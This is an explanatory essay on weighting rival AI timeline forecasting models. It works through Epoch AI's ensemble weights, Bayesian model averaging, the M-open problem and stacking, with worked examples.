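# How to weight rival AI timeline models that have no track record

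## What are the rival timeline models, and what does a weight on one of them mean?

A timeline model is an explicit calculation that turns assumptions and data into a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence reaches some milestone. The milestone is often transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Other models forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any cognitive task as well as people can, or the full automation of one kind of work, such as programming. Researchers have published many of these models since 2020, and their dates differ widely. Of five models that the research institute Epoch AI reviewed in January 2023, one gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2052 and another reached 50% only after the year 3000.

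People who have to plan around TAI but don't want to rely on a single model can combine several into one distribution. Such a set of models is called an ensemble, and each model's weight is its share of the combined distribution. Weights are never negative and they sum to one. A weather service can set its weights based on which of its models did best last winter. Nobody can do that for models of when TAI will arrive, because it hasn't arrived yet.

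### How four of the models reach a date

Most timeline models start from computation. Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations); GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 10²³. Better algorithms get the same performance out of fewer operations, so forecasters work with effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If the algorithms of some later year need a tenth of the FLOP that those of 2020 needed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that year counts as 10²⁷ in 2020 terms. (The forecasting group AI Futures Project points out a catch: "the same performance" has no meaning until someone picks a measure of capability.)

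The compute requirement is the effective compute that a model assumes is enough to train TAI. With those two quantities the date is the first year $t$ in which

$$C(t) \times A(t) \ge R$$

where $C(t)$ is the computation in the largest affordable training run, $A(t)$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to the base year, and $R$ is the requirement. A requirement a trillion times above the starting point is twelve years away if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and twenty years away if it grows fourfold.

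**Biological anchors.** Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated $R$ from biology. The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, so she asked how much computation it took to produce one. The question has several answers. A "lifetime" anchor counts what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32, and leads to a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. An "evolution" anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹. Four more hypotheses fall in between. They use the brain's processing speed to guess how large a transformative model would be, and then work out what training it would cost:

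$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations per second of the system's experience, $H$ is the number of seconds of experience in one useful training example, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of examples a system with $P$ adjustable parameters needs. Cotra called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty. She let it range from one second to several years and split that range into short, medium and long hypotheses. A "genome" anchor sets $P$ to the number of bytes in human DNA. She gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to the short hypothesis, 30% to the medium, 15% to the long, 10% to the genome anchor and 10% to the evolution anchor. She left the remaining 10% for the chance that every anchor is too low.

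The other half of the calculation is when anyone could afford that much computation. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and spending on one training run grows until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, the two halves give an 8% chance of TAI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

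**Semi-informative priors.** Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used no compute requirement. He asked how likely AGI would look to someone who knew when the research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded. His announcement, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, and dates the field from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth. A separate summary by Epoch AI explains the basic version, in which each calendar year is one trial with the same unknown chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance.

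Laplace's rule of succession, the classical formula for this situation, gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of success after $n$ failures. With 64 failed years by 2020, that chance is 1 in 66. But the rule also implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year, which is not credible. Davidson instead chose the first-trial probability $p_1$ on other grounds. In the simplest such rule, the chance after $n$ failures is $1/(1/p_1+n)$. If $p_1$ is 1 in 300, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance of at least one success in the thirty years to 2050 is about 8%. Davidson also varied the starting date and the definition of a trial, for instance by counting researcher-years, so that recent years, which had more researchers, count for more. Epoch AI's table lists 11% by 2050 for this approach.

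The second model, Davidson's **takeoff model** (2023), keeps Cotra's requirement and adds a feedback loop. Well before anyone has built TAI, AI that can do part of AI research adds to human labour, so effective compute grows faster and reaches the requirement sooner. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. The speed-up grows as AI automates more of the tasks. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) estimates that the loop brings the forecast forward by about ten years, with a median of 2043 for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested either this model or Cotra's.

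**The AI Futures Model**, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, bases its compute requirement on AI systems' measured performance instead of on the brain. Its original yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks, and Sarma and colleagues report that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model extrapolates the horizon as effective compute grows, up to the length that its builders think corresponds to an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The effective compute at that point is the compute requirement. A feedback loop like Davidson's then helps determine how soon the industry reaches it.

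The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the extrapolation. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one of the model's 33 parameters, which governs whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could alone move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model in the title has eight parameters. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) and the other on the revenue of the leading AI company.

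### Five models and their weights

Epoch AI's January 2023 review, our running example, covers biological anchors, semi-informative priors and three less well-known models. The insights-based model starts from a guess at the fraction of the discoveries needed for AI that people have already made, and assumes the rest arrive at a steady rate. The whole brain emulation model forecasts when computers could simulate a human brain in detail. This requires hardware, money, brain scanning and neuroscience, so the forecast is the date when the last of these becomes available. The phase transitions model uses the number of times the world economy doubled between past changes in its mode of growth to estimate when the next change will come.

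Eight members of Epoch AI's staff each divided a total weight of one among the five, and the last column holds the averages.

| Model | TAI by 2030 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
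| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Published weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | |

These figures are out of date as a forecast, but they are useful because Epoch AI published every number the calculation needs, which few others have done. Current forecasts are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues found that central estimates for AGI from compute-based models and prediction markets fall in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier still. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August his median was November 2027. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

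To combine the five, multiply each model's probability for a given year by its weight and add up the results. If $T$ is the arrival date, $P_i(T \le t)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to arrival by year $t$, and $w_i$ is its weight, then

$$P(T \le t) = \sum_i w_i \, P_i(T \le t), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

For 2050 this gives

$$0.50 \times 47 + 0.28 \times 11 + 0.03 \times 8 + 0.03 \times 25 + 0.16 \times 8 = 28.85,$$

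or about 29%. The published figure is 27% because Epoch AI first fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each model's known points and averaged the curves. For the same reason the plain sum gives 6% for 2030 and 51% for 2100, where the review has 8% and 54%. Every worked example below averages probabilities linearly, in the way just shown.

The average is taken over the models' probabilities for a fixed year. Their median dates can't be averaged, because the review gives two of them only as "after 2100" and a third as after 3000. In Epoch AI's calculation, the combined distribution has a median of 2089, which differs from the median of each of the five models.

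Biological anchors supplies 23.5 of the 28.85 points. Whole brain emulation has the second-highest probability for 2050 but supplies less than one point, because hardly anyone gave it weight. Moving a tenth of the total weight from semi-informative priors to biological anchors would raise the combined probability by 3.6 points. Depending on the weights, it can fall anywhere from 8% to 47%, the lowest and highest figures in the column. Epoch AI warned that the combined dates are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the aggregation method.

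The five models forecast slightly different events. Davidson's target was AGI, and the brain emulation model has no date for TAI, only for a technology that might bring it about. Epoch AI flagged this and averaged the models anyway. It is hard to see what else it could have done with the published numbers, but some of the spread in the table comes from differing definitions, which weighting can't remove.

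### Three things a weight can mean

The 0.50 weight on biological anchors could measure at least three things, and Epoch AI's review gives two of them.

A weight can mean the probability that a model's assumptions are true. Epoch AI justified its linear average this way. It calculated the chance of transformative AI (TAI) as P(Model 1 assumptions) × P(TAI given Model 1 assumptions), plus the same product for each other model, and used the weights as the first factor. This is the law of total probability, and it holds only when exactly one of the listed sets of assumptions is true.

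Cotra's weights inside the biological anchors model come close to meeting that condition. Each is her probability that the real requirement is distributed roughly as that hypothesis predicts. She reserved 10% for "none of the above", and assumed no TAI this century in that case. Epoch AI's five weights sum to one, which leaves no probability that all five models are wrong. A reviewer who thought there was a 20% chance of that would have to shrink the sum for 2050 from 29% to 23%, then estimate how likely TAI is in the remaining fifth of cases. Depending on that estimate, the total could be anything from 23% to 43%.

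The five sets of assumptions are also not mutually exclusive. Cotra's route could produce TAI in 2052, and computers powerful enough to emulate a brain could still arrive in 2064 in the same world. Semi-informative priors makes hardly any claim about how AI works that conflicts with Cotra's, since it describes what to expect if one ignores most of the evidence. So weights in this sense need arguments about the world, such as whether computation is the bottleneck and whether the brain is a fair guide to how much is enough. They also need a complete list of alternatives that do not overlap.

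Epoch AI also described its weights as the "relative trustworthiness" of the models. Trusting a model's predictions is different from believing its assumptions, because a model with false assumptions can predict well. For example, a straight line through the time-horizon data leaves out nearly everything about how companies build AI, but it might still predict better than a detailed model of that process.

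The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update weights methods by trust. Each author put weights on the three ways of setting the requirement (uplift, revenue and time horizon), and the model mixed the results. The project says uplift got the most weight because it is clearer what value of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder, and because uplift's growth looks closer to exponential, though time horizon is easier to measure. The weights measure how far each author would rely on each method. They cannot be probabilities that a method is the true one, because all three extrapolations could be sound at once. Such weights would normally rest on a record of good predictions, by the model itself or by others of its kind. Without that record, they have to rest on other reasons to expect a method to be reliable, such as those the AI Futures Project gives.

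On the remaining reading, a weight is a coefficient chosen to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible, not a measure of how good the model is on its own. Suppose that three models forecast a measurable quantity, such as next year's benchmark scores, and that none of them errs systematically in one direction. Models A and B always make identical errors, with an average squared error of 1. Model C has an average squared error of 1.5, but its errors are unrelated to theirs. Weights inversely proportional to each model's squared error would be 0.375 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.25 for C, and the combination would have an average squared error of about 0.66. The weights that minimise the error are 0.6 for A and B together and 0.4 for C, which reduce it to 0.60. C gets more weight than the 0.3 that A and B would each get in an even split, even though it is the least accurate model, because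 A and B duplicate each other's errors and C's errors can partly offset theirs.

Estimating coefficients like these requires resolved cases, so that we can measure the models' errors and how they correlate. Arguments about plausibility cannot replace those cases, because two equally plausible models can still be wrong together. For example, Cotra's model and Davidson's takeoff model share a compute requirement, so if that requirement is badly off, both models are too.

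The choice of meaning changes the numbers. If the takeoff model were added to Epoch AI's five, someone who reads weights as probabilities of being true should take most of its weight from the 0.50 already on biological anchors, because the takeoff model is largely a refinement of the same hypothesis. Someone who reads weights as trust, and trusts the two models equally, would also give the takeoff model 0.50 and then rescale all the weights to sum to one. The two models would then hold two thirds of the weight, and the other four would each lose a third of theirs, despite no new evidence against them. Someone who wants the most accurate combination needs to know how often the two models err together before choosing weights.

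### What "no track record" means

A model's track record is the set of its past predictions that someone has checked against what happened. Compute-based timeline models have a partial one, because each implies near-term predictions about how fast spending on training runs will grow, chips will get cheaper, and algorithms will improve. People can check these within a few years, long before the arrival date. Analysts have checked several of Cotra's, and Astral Codex Ten reports that she was close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithmic progress.

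For arrival dates, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Holden Karnofsky wrote on the blog Cold Takes that the biological anchors method "doesn't have much history", unlike climate modelling, which large numbers of experts have worked on for decades. He still thought it was the best method available.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, and his forecast failed when that year passed without it. The models in Epoch AI's table are harder to test this way because they spread their probability over decades or centuries. None gave TAI more than an 8% chance by 2030, so a few years without it hardly count against any of them. Astral Codex Ten bases its judgment that Cotra's date in the 2050s is no longer plausible on corrected inputs and the shift in newer forecasts.

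Accurate inputs also do not show that a model's date is right. People can estimate $C(t)$ and $A(t)$ in the inequality above every year and compare them with what a model assumed, but they cannot measure $R$ until somebody has trained a transformative system. Cotra's candidates for $R$ run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

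## Why can't Bayesian model averaging supply the weights?

Statisticians have a standard method for weighting rival models, Bayesian model averaging. It treats each weight as the probability that the model is true and uses Bayes' theorem to revise that probability as data come in. If $P(M_i)$ is the weight on model $i$ before the data (the prior weight) and $y$ stands for the data, the weight afterwards is

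$$P(M_i \mid y) = \frac{P(M_i)\, p(y \mid M_i)}{\sum_j P(M_j)\, p(y \mid M_j)}.$$

The factor $p(y \mid M_i)$ is the likelihood, the probability that model $i$ gave to the data before they came in. Most models have parameters with uncertain values, such as a growth rate, which we can call $\theta$. The likelihood is then an average over the possible values, and each value counts in proportion to how plausible the model's builders thought it beforehand:

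$$p(y \mid M_i) = \int p(y \mid \theta, M_i)\, p(\theta \mid M_i)\, d\theta.$$

Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. The formula shifts weight from models that gave the data a low probability to models that gave them a high one, and it determines how much to shift. But timeline models have trouble meeting all four of its requirements: data to which every model assigns a probability, a target that all the models share, a set of prior weights, and a list of candidates that includes the true model.

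### Updating on whether TAI has arrived

Every model in Epoch AI's table gives a probability that TAI arrives by a certain year, so we can score all five on whether it does. Suppose 2030 passes without TAI. Biological anchors gave an 8% chance of arrival by then, so its likelihood is 0.92. The other likelihoods, in the table's order, are 0.94, 0.96, 0.99 and 0.97. We get the new weights by multiplying each likelihood by the model's prior weight and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.937. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for three other outcomes.

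| Model | Prior weight | No TAI by 2030 | No TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2030 | TAI from 2031 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

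The weights barely change if TAI fails to arrive by 2030, because they change according to the ratios between the models' likelihoods, which are all close to one. For example, the ratio for biological anchors against semi-informative priors is 0.92/0.94, or 0.98.

Another 27 years without TAI, until 2050, would be only weak evidence against biological anchors. Biological anchors gave a 53% chance of no TAI by then and semi-informative priors gave 89%, a ratio of 0.60. Even a whole century without TAI would leave biological anchors with a weight of 0.22.

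All five models assign a similarly low probability to arrival by 2030. Arrival by then would therefore shift little weight between them, because Bayes' theorem changes the relative weight of two models by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened. Biological anchors gave arrival by 2030 a probability of 8% and semi-informative priors gave it 6%, a ratio of only 1.33.

The last column is different because biological anchors assigns 39 points of probability to the years from 2031 to 2050, while semi-informative priors assigns 5. TAI arriving in that period would therefore resolve most of the difference between the models, but the evidence would come too late to help forecast when TAI will arrive.

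Updating the weights changes the combined forecast even less. If there is no TAI by 2030, the chance of TAI by 2050 is 24.1% with the updated weights and 24.4% with the original ones. Both are below the original 29% because every model's forecast no longer includes the years to 2030.

### Why the models can't share more data

AI's arrival is a single event, so it gives only one observation on which to score the models. Monthly data on chips, spending, algorithms and benchmarks would provide many more, but most of the models don't assign probabilities to them.

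The semi-informative priors model is the clearest case, because it updates only on whether anyone has built AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists as a weakness that the approach leaves out evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. Benchmark scores therefore can't count for or against the model. The phase transitions model has no variable for benchmarks either.

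Leaving a model unscored on the data it doesn't cover won't work. Likelihoods multiply, so a model that gave 80% to each of ten independent events, all of which then happened, has a likelihood of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A model that made no predictions about those events would keep a likelihood of 1 and score higher than the model that made ten good predictions.

Other models do cover an input but fix it at a single number. In Davidson's central estimate, for instance, the number of researcher-years grows by 11% a year. Taken literally, that gives 12% growth zero probability, and a single zero is enough to remove a model permanently. Davidson obviously didn't mean it literally, so a scorer would add a margin of error, but the size of that margin then decides the result. If actual growth turns out to be 14%, a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of three points gives a likelihood 18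 times as high as one with a standard deviation of one point.

Another problem is that the models forecast different milestones. Steel's review of the method, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2019), applies the averaging formula to a quantity with "a common interpretation across models", but TAI, AGI and the Automated Coder are not one quantity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which summarises several of these forecasts, warns that forecasters do not always define their capability thresholds precisely.

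Scoring a model on an event other than the one it forecasts can reverse its score. Suppose that in 2029 a company builds a system that meets Davidson's definition of AGI, but the world economy takes another decade to change much. Semi-informative priors then gets a likelihood of 0.94 for 2030 if it is scored on TAI, but 0.06 if it is scored on its own target, AGI. Such a delay is plausible. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when it affects society, and note that productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

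Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows development, that condition fails, and a late arrival isn't evidence about whether their forecast was good.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood has to be the probability a model assigned to the data *before* its builders used them. Otherwise the model gets credit for reproducing numbers its builders put into it.

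The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model shows how hard it is to avoid scoring a model on data used to build it. Lifland and colleagues fitted a curve relating AI capabilities to the leading company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a scale that merges many benchmarks). They also set the model's present rate of coding uplift partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Scoring the model on revenue or uplift up to that summer would therefore tell us very little. Those figures are new to Cotra's 2020 model, but they can't test it because it doesn't cover revenue or uplift. A fair comparison of the two models can use only data that are new to both, which began to accumulate in the second half of 2026. Each time the builders refit the AI Futures Model, the comparison has to start again with newer data, unless somebody keeps scoring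 the old version.

Prior weights have the same problem. Epoch AI's staff had already watched several years of AI progress when they chose theirs. Epoch AI explains that whole brain emulation got a low weight, 0.03, partly because it relies on projections of computation that had not held up. That is a sensible reason, but anyone who starts from 0.03 and then penalises the model again for those projections counts the same failure twice.

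The formula can't supply prior weights, and its output doesn't show when they are bad. Steel describes one trap, which statisticians call dilution. If a set contains many similar models, equal prior weights give their shared idea a large total weight because people have written many versions of it. One remedy is to divide the prior weight equally among theories first, and then among the versions of each. For timelines, somebody would have to decide whether Davidson's takeoff model is a new theory or a version of Cotra's. Such choices might matter less with abundant data, but the only evidence so far is that the forecast AI hasn't arrived, which leaves the final weights almost exactly equal to the prior ones.

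### When none of the models is true

Bayesian model averaging was designed for the M-closed setting, in which one of the candidate models is true. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan, 2024) calls this a critical assumption of the method. In the M-open setting, people know that none of the candidate models is true, and they can't write down the true one.

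The set of timeline models is M-open. Nobody thinks AI progress literally consists of yearly trials with a fixed chance of success, or that the compute requirement must match one of Cotra's anchors. One could try to close the set by adding an entry for "none of these", as Cotra did inside her own model. But the formula needs a likelihood for that entry too, and nobody can calculate the probability of no TAI by 2030 if all five models are wrong. Suppose a reviewer gives "none of these" a prior weight of 0.20, and TAI has not arrived by 2030. The weight rises to 0.21 if the reviewer assumes that non-arrival was certain under that entry, but falls to 0.12 if they assume it had a 50% chance. So a guess about an unspecified model would affect the weights more than any evidence the outcome provides about the five specified ones.

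Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that when the true model is not among the candidates, Bayesian model averaging ends up putting all the weight on a single candidate as data accumulate. That candidate is the one closest to the truth, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens, but it can still be badly wrong.

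Suppose, for example, that two models forecast a long series of yes-or-no questions. Model A gives every question a 60% chance of "yes", and model B gives every question 90%. The answer is "yes" 75% of the time, so both models are wrong, but an even mixture of the two would be exactly right. If the models start with equal weights, Bayesian model averaging gives A a weight of 0.70 after 20 questions with 15 "yes" answers. After 100 questions with 75 "yes" answers, A's weight is 0.99, and the combined forecast has dropped from 75% to 60%.

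Model A is only slightly better than model B, and each question multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.043 on average. Over a hundred questions, though, the odds grow by a factor of about 70. Bayesian model averaging can't settle at an even split, because it weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, not by how well a mixture of the two would predict.

This also happens with real data. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write statistical models to predict American counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires, with 250 candidates for each hazard. They fitted the usable candidates to 20 counties per hazard. Bayesian model averaging gave one candidate a weight of at least 0.998 every time. Stacking, an alternative method, split most of the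 weight between two candidates, for instance 0.59 and 0.41 for floods.

The two methods predicted losses in ten further counties about equally well, so the concentration did not visibly reduce accuracy there. But anyone who read those weights as probabilities would have concluded after 20 observations that the choice of model was settled, with no reason to think the true model was on the list. Planners combine timeline models largely to keep the disagreement visible, so a method that hides it after a few dozen data points suits them poorly.

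### Ranges that nobody can check

The marginal likelihood also depends on how widely a model's builders spread their probability over each parameter before seeing the data. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose value probably lies between −1 and 1. A bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10, 100 or 1,000 gives almost no information about where in that interval the value lies. Yet raising the scale from 10 to 100 cuts the model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly 10, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 cuts the probability by a factor of roughly 100.

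Two copies of a compute-based timeline model might differ only in their priors for annual growth in training computation. One spreads its probability evenly between zero and one order of magnitude a year, and the other between zero and three. If precise measurements then put growth at half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, both copies would have the same growth rate and the same arrival date. But the first would get three times the weight of the second, because the second spread its probability over a range three times as wide.

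In one sense this is fair, since the first copy made the sharper prediction. But people who build timeline models often choose wide ranges to admit ignorance, and they don't expect to be scored on the width. When the only data are that TAI hasn't arrived, a wide range can even increase a model's weight. Epoch AI reports that Cotra's anchors run from about 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. If she had moved more probability to the top of that range, her model would have given a higher probability to no TAI by 2030 and gained weight for it.

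Steel notes that model weights remain sensitive to prior assumptions even as the sample grows, whereas estimates of the parameters within a given model are usually much more robust.

### Stacking needs resolved cases

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for the M-open setting. It drops the question of which model is true and looks for the mixture that would have predicted best on cases already observed. With $n$ cases, the weights are the ones that achieve

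$$\max_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k \, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$ and $y_{-i}$ is all the other outcomes. For each case, the analyst fits each model without that case and records the probability the model gives to its outcome. Leaving the case out prevents a model from scoring well on an outcome it was fitted to.

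In the example of models A and B, where 75 of 100 questions resolved "yes", stacking gives the models equal weights and a combined forecast of 75%, which is correct. Stacking may be the solution for someone with plenty of resolved questions.

Stacking works badly with few cases. After four questions, it gives A and B equal weights only if exactly three answers were "yes". If all four were, B gets all the weight, and if two or fewer were, A does. There is a 58% chance that one model gets all the weight. Even after 100 questions, chance alone would typically put A's weight anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.64. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, justify stacking by what happens as the number of cases grows without limit.

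There are no resolved cases for arrival dates. If we treated "no TAI by 2030" as the first one, stacking would give whole brain emulation a weight of 1.00, because its 99% was the highest probability any of the five models gave to that outcome. Epoch AI's staff had given whole brain emulation a weight of 0.03. If TAI did arrive by 2030, biological anchors would get all the weight. Near-term questions about chips or benchmarks could supply more cases, but stacking would then find the best weights for forecasting chips or benchmarks, not arrival dates.

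### Can averaging work anyway?

Many statisticians use Bayesian model averaging without believing that any of their models is true. Steel says the M-open setting is more realistic in economics, but he still recommends the method. He treats a prior weight as a belief that a model will be a useful proxy for the process behind the data, so he sees no great contradiction in giving weight to models he knows are false. He also quotes the statistician Edward George, who argued that averaging can improve on a single chosen model even when every model in the set is wrong, because a mixture can approximate processes that none of its members describes.

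According to Steel and to Le and Clarke, Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen treat a model as one of the actions open to a forecaster. The forecaster picks the combination of models with the smallest expected loss, and estimates that loss by checking how well the combination predicts cases left out of the fitting. This doesn't require assuming that any model is true. Le and Clarke suggest that the prior weight then becomes a "sort of pseudo-belief", the weight one would give the model in advance as a tool for prediction.

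Le and Clarke proved that this estimate of the loss becomes accurate as cases accumulate, but only in the M-complete setting, where a true model exists and people can conceive of it but can't use it directly. They say the convergence isn't defined for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true model. Clyde and Iversen still got good results on such problems in practice.

This reply seems right about averaging in general. The fact that every timeline model is false is not a good reason to refuse to combine them. But the reply helps much less with choosing the weights. George's comparison was between a mixture and a single selected model, so it supports using more than one model. Clyde and Iversen's method is a form of stacking and, like any other form, needs observed cases. The economists in Steel's review have such cases, and one well-known data set on economic growth covers 72 countries.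 Timeline forecasters don't, because they are trying to predict something that will happen once.

### Where updating does work

This kind of updating works as intended in one place in the timelines literature, inside a single model. Davidson was unsure which settings to use in his formula, so he spread prior weights over several combinations of settings, which he calls update rules. He then revised the weights because nobody had built AGI by 2020.

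The calculation is short. In the simplest kind of rule, with a first-trial probability of $p_1$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is

$$\frac{1/p_1 - 1}{1/p_1 + n - 1}.$$

A rule with $p_1 = 1/100$ gives a probability of 99/163, or 0.61, to AGI not being developed in the 64 years up to 2020. A rule with $p_1 = 1/1000$ gives it 0.94, so equal prior weights on the two rules become 0.39 and 0.61. If the two rules instead have $p_1 = 1/10$ and $p_1 = 1/100$, the first gives this outcome a probability of 0.12, and equal prior weights become 0.17 and 0.83. This update lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 10%.

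It works because the rules all forecast AGI under the same definition and all give a probability to the same 64 years of failure. The optimistic rules also gave early AGI a high enough probability for the failure to lower their weights noticeably. To avoid counting the failure twice, Davidson says a rule's initial weight should not take it into account, so it would be wrong to start a rule at a low weight because it predicted early AGI.

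The weights still depend largely on judgment. In his central estimate, Davidson gives initial weights of 30% each to trials measured in calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He says he set these by intuition. For first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, the range he prefers, updating the weights shifts the chance of AGI by 2036 less than one percentage point.

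Davidson also used the update to test his assumptions. If "AGI is impossible" starts at 20% and the alternative is a rule with a first-trial probability of 1/10, then the failure to build AGI by 2020 raises "impossible" to 67%. He found that implausible and took it as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities that high. This is reasonable, but it means he chose the rules partly based on what he thought the posterior weights should be.

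A similar calculation should be possible for Cotra's anchors. They share a target and a forecast of affordable computation, and each implies a probability that nobody would have trained a transformative system by now. The calculation would shift weight away from the lifetime anchor, which requires the least computation, but we couldn't use it to decide how much weight the biological anchors model should get relative to a different kind of model.

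### What timeline models would have to publish

To extend this kind of updating to rival models, their builders would have to release more than an arrival date. At a minimum, each model would need to come with:

- Probability distributions for an agreed list of near-term quantities, such as the computation in the largest training run at the end of next year, the price of chips, and scores on named benchmarks. These should be joint distributions. If training runs grow faster than expected, benchmark scores will probably be high too, and multiplying separate probabilities would treat one surprise as several.
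- A distribution for one shared milestone, with a test for deciding when it has happened. A model of some other milestone, such as the Automated Coder, could add a distribution for the delay between the two.
- A forecast without conditions. If the model assumes no government slowdown, its builders could publish the probability of a slowdown and a second forecast for that case.
- The date of the last data used to build it, and a frozen copy that people can go on scoring after the builders have moved to a new version.
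- The range given to each parameter before fitting, so that others can widen or narrow it and see how far the weights move.

The AI Futures Model comes closest. Anyone can run it online, its builders publish their own parameter estimates, and it already produces paths for coding uplift and the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has no forecast of TAI and none that allows for slowdowns.

Older models are harder to include. Somebody could add a margin of error to each growth rate in Cotra's spreadsheet, but they would be choosing those margins after seeing six years of outcomes. New models would require only modest extra work, and a shared list of predictions would also provide some cases for stacking. Scoring ten quantities every quarter would produce 40 cases a year, but these would provide far less information than 40 independent cases, because most of them depend on how much a handful of companies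 spend on computation.

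## Can reviewers' judgment of plausibility justify the weights?

Timeline models can't yet be scored against outcomes, so people who combine them usually ask reviewers how plausible each one is. Epoch AI got the weights in the running example this way and published every reviewer's answers, so we can see how much the combined forecast depends on which reviewers are asked.

### Eight reviewers, five models

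Epoch AI asked eight staff members how likely it was that each model's assumptions and methodology were "essentially accurate". It scaled each person's answers to sum to one, then averaged the results across the eight. The last column below shows the chance of TAI by 2050 using each person's weights alone.

| Respondent | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Insights | Brain emulation | Phase transitions | TAI by 2050 |
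|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 28% |

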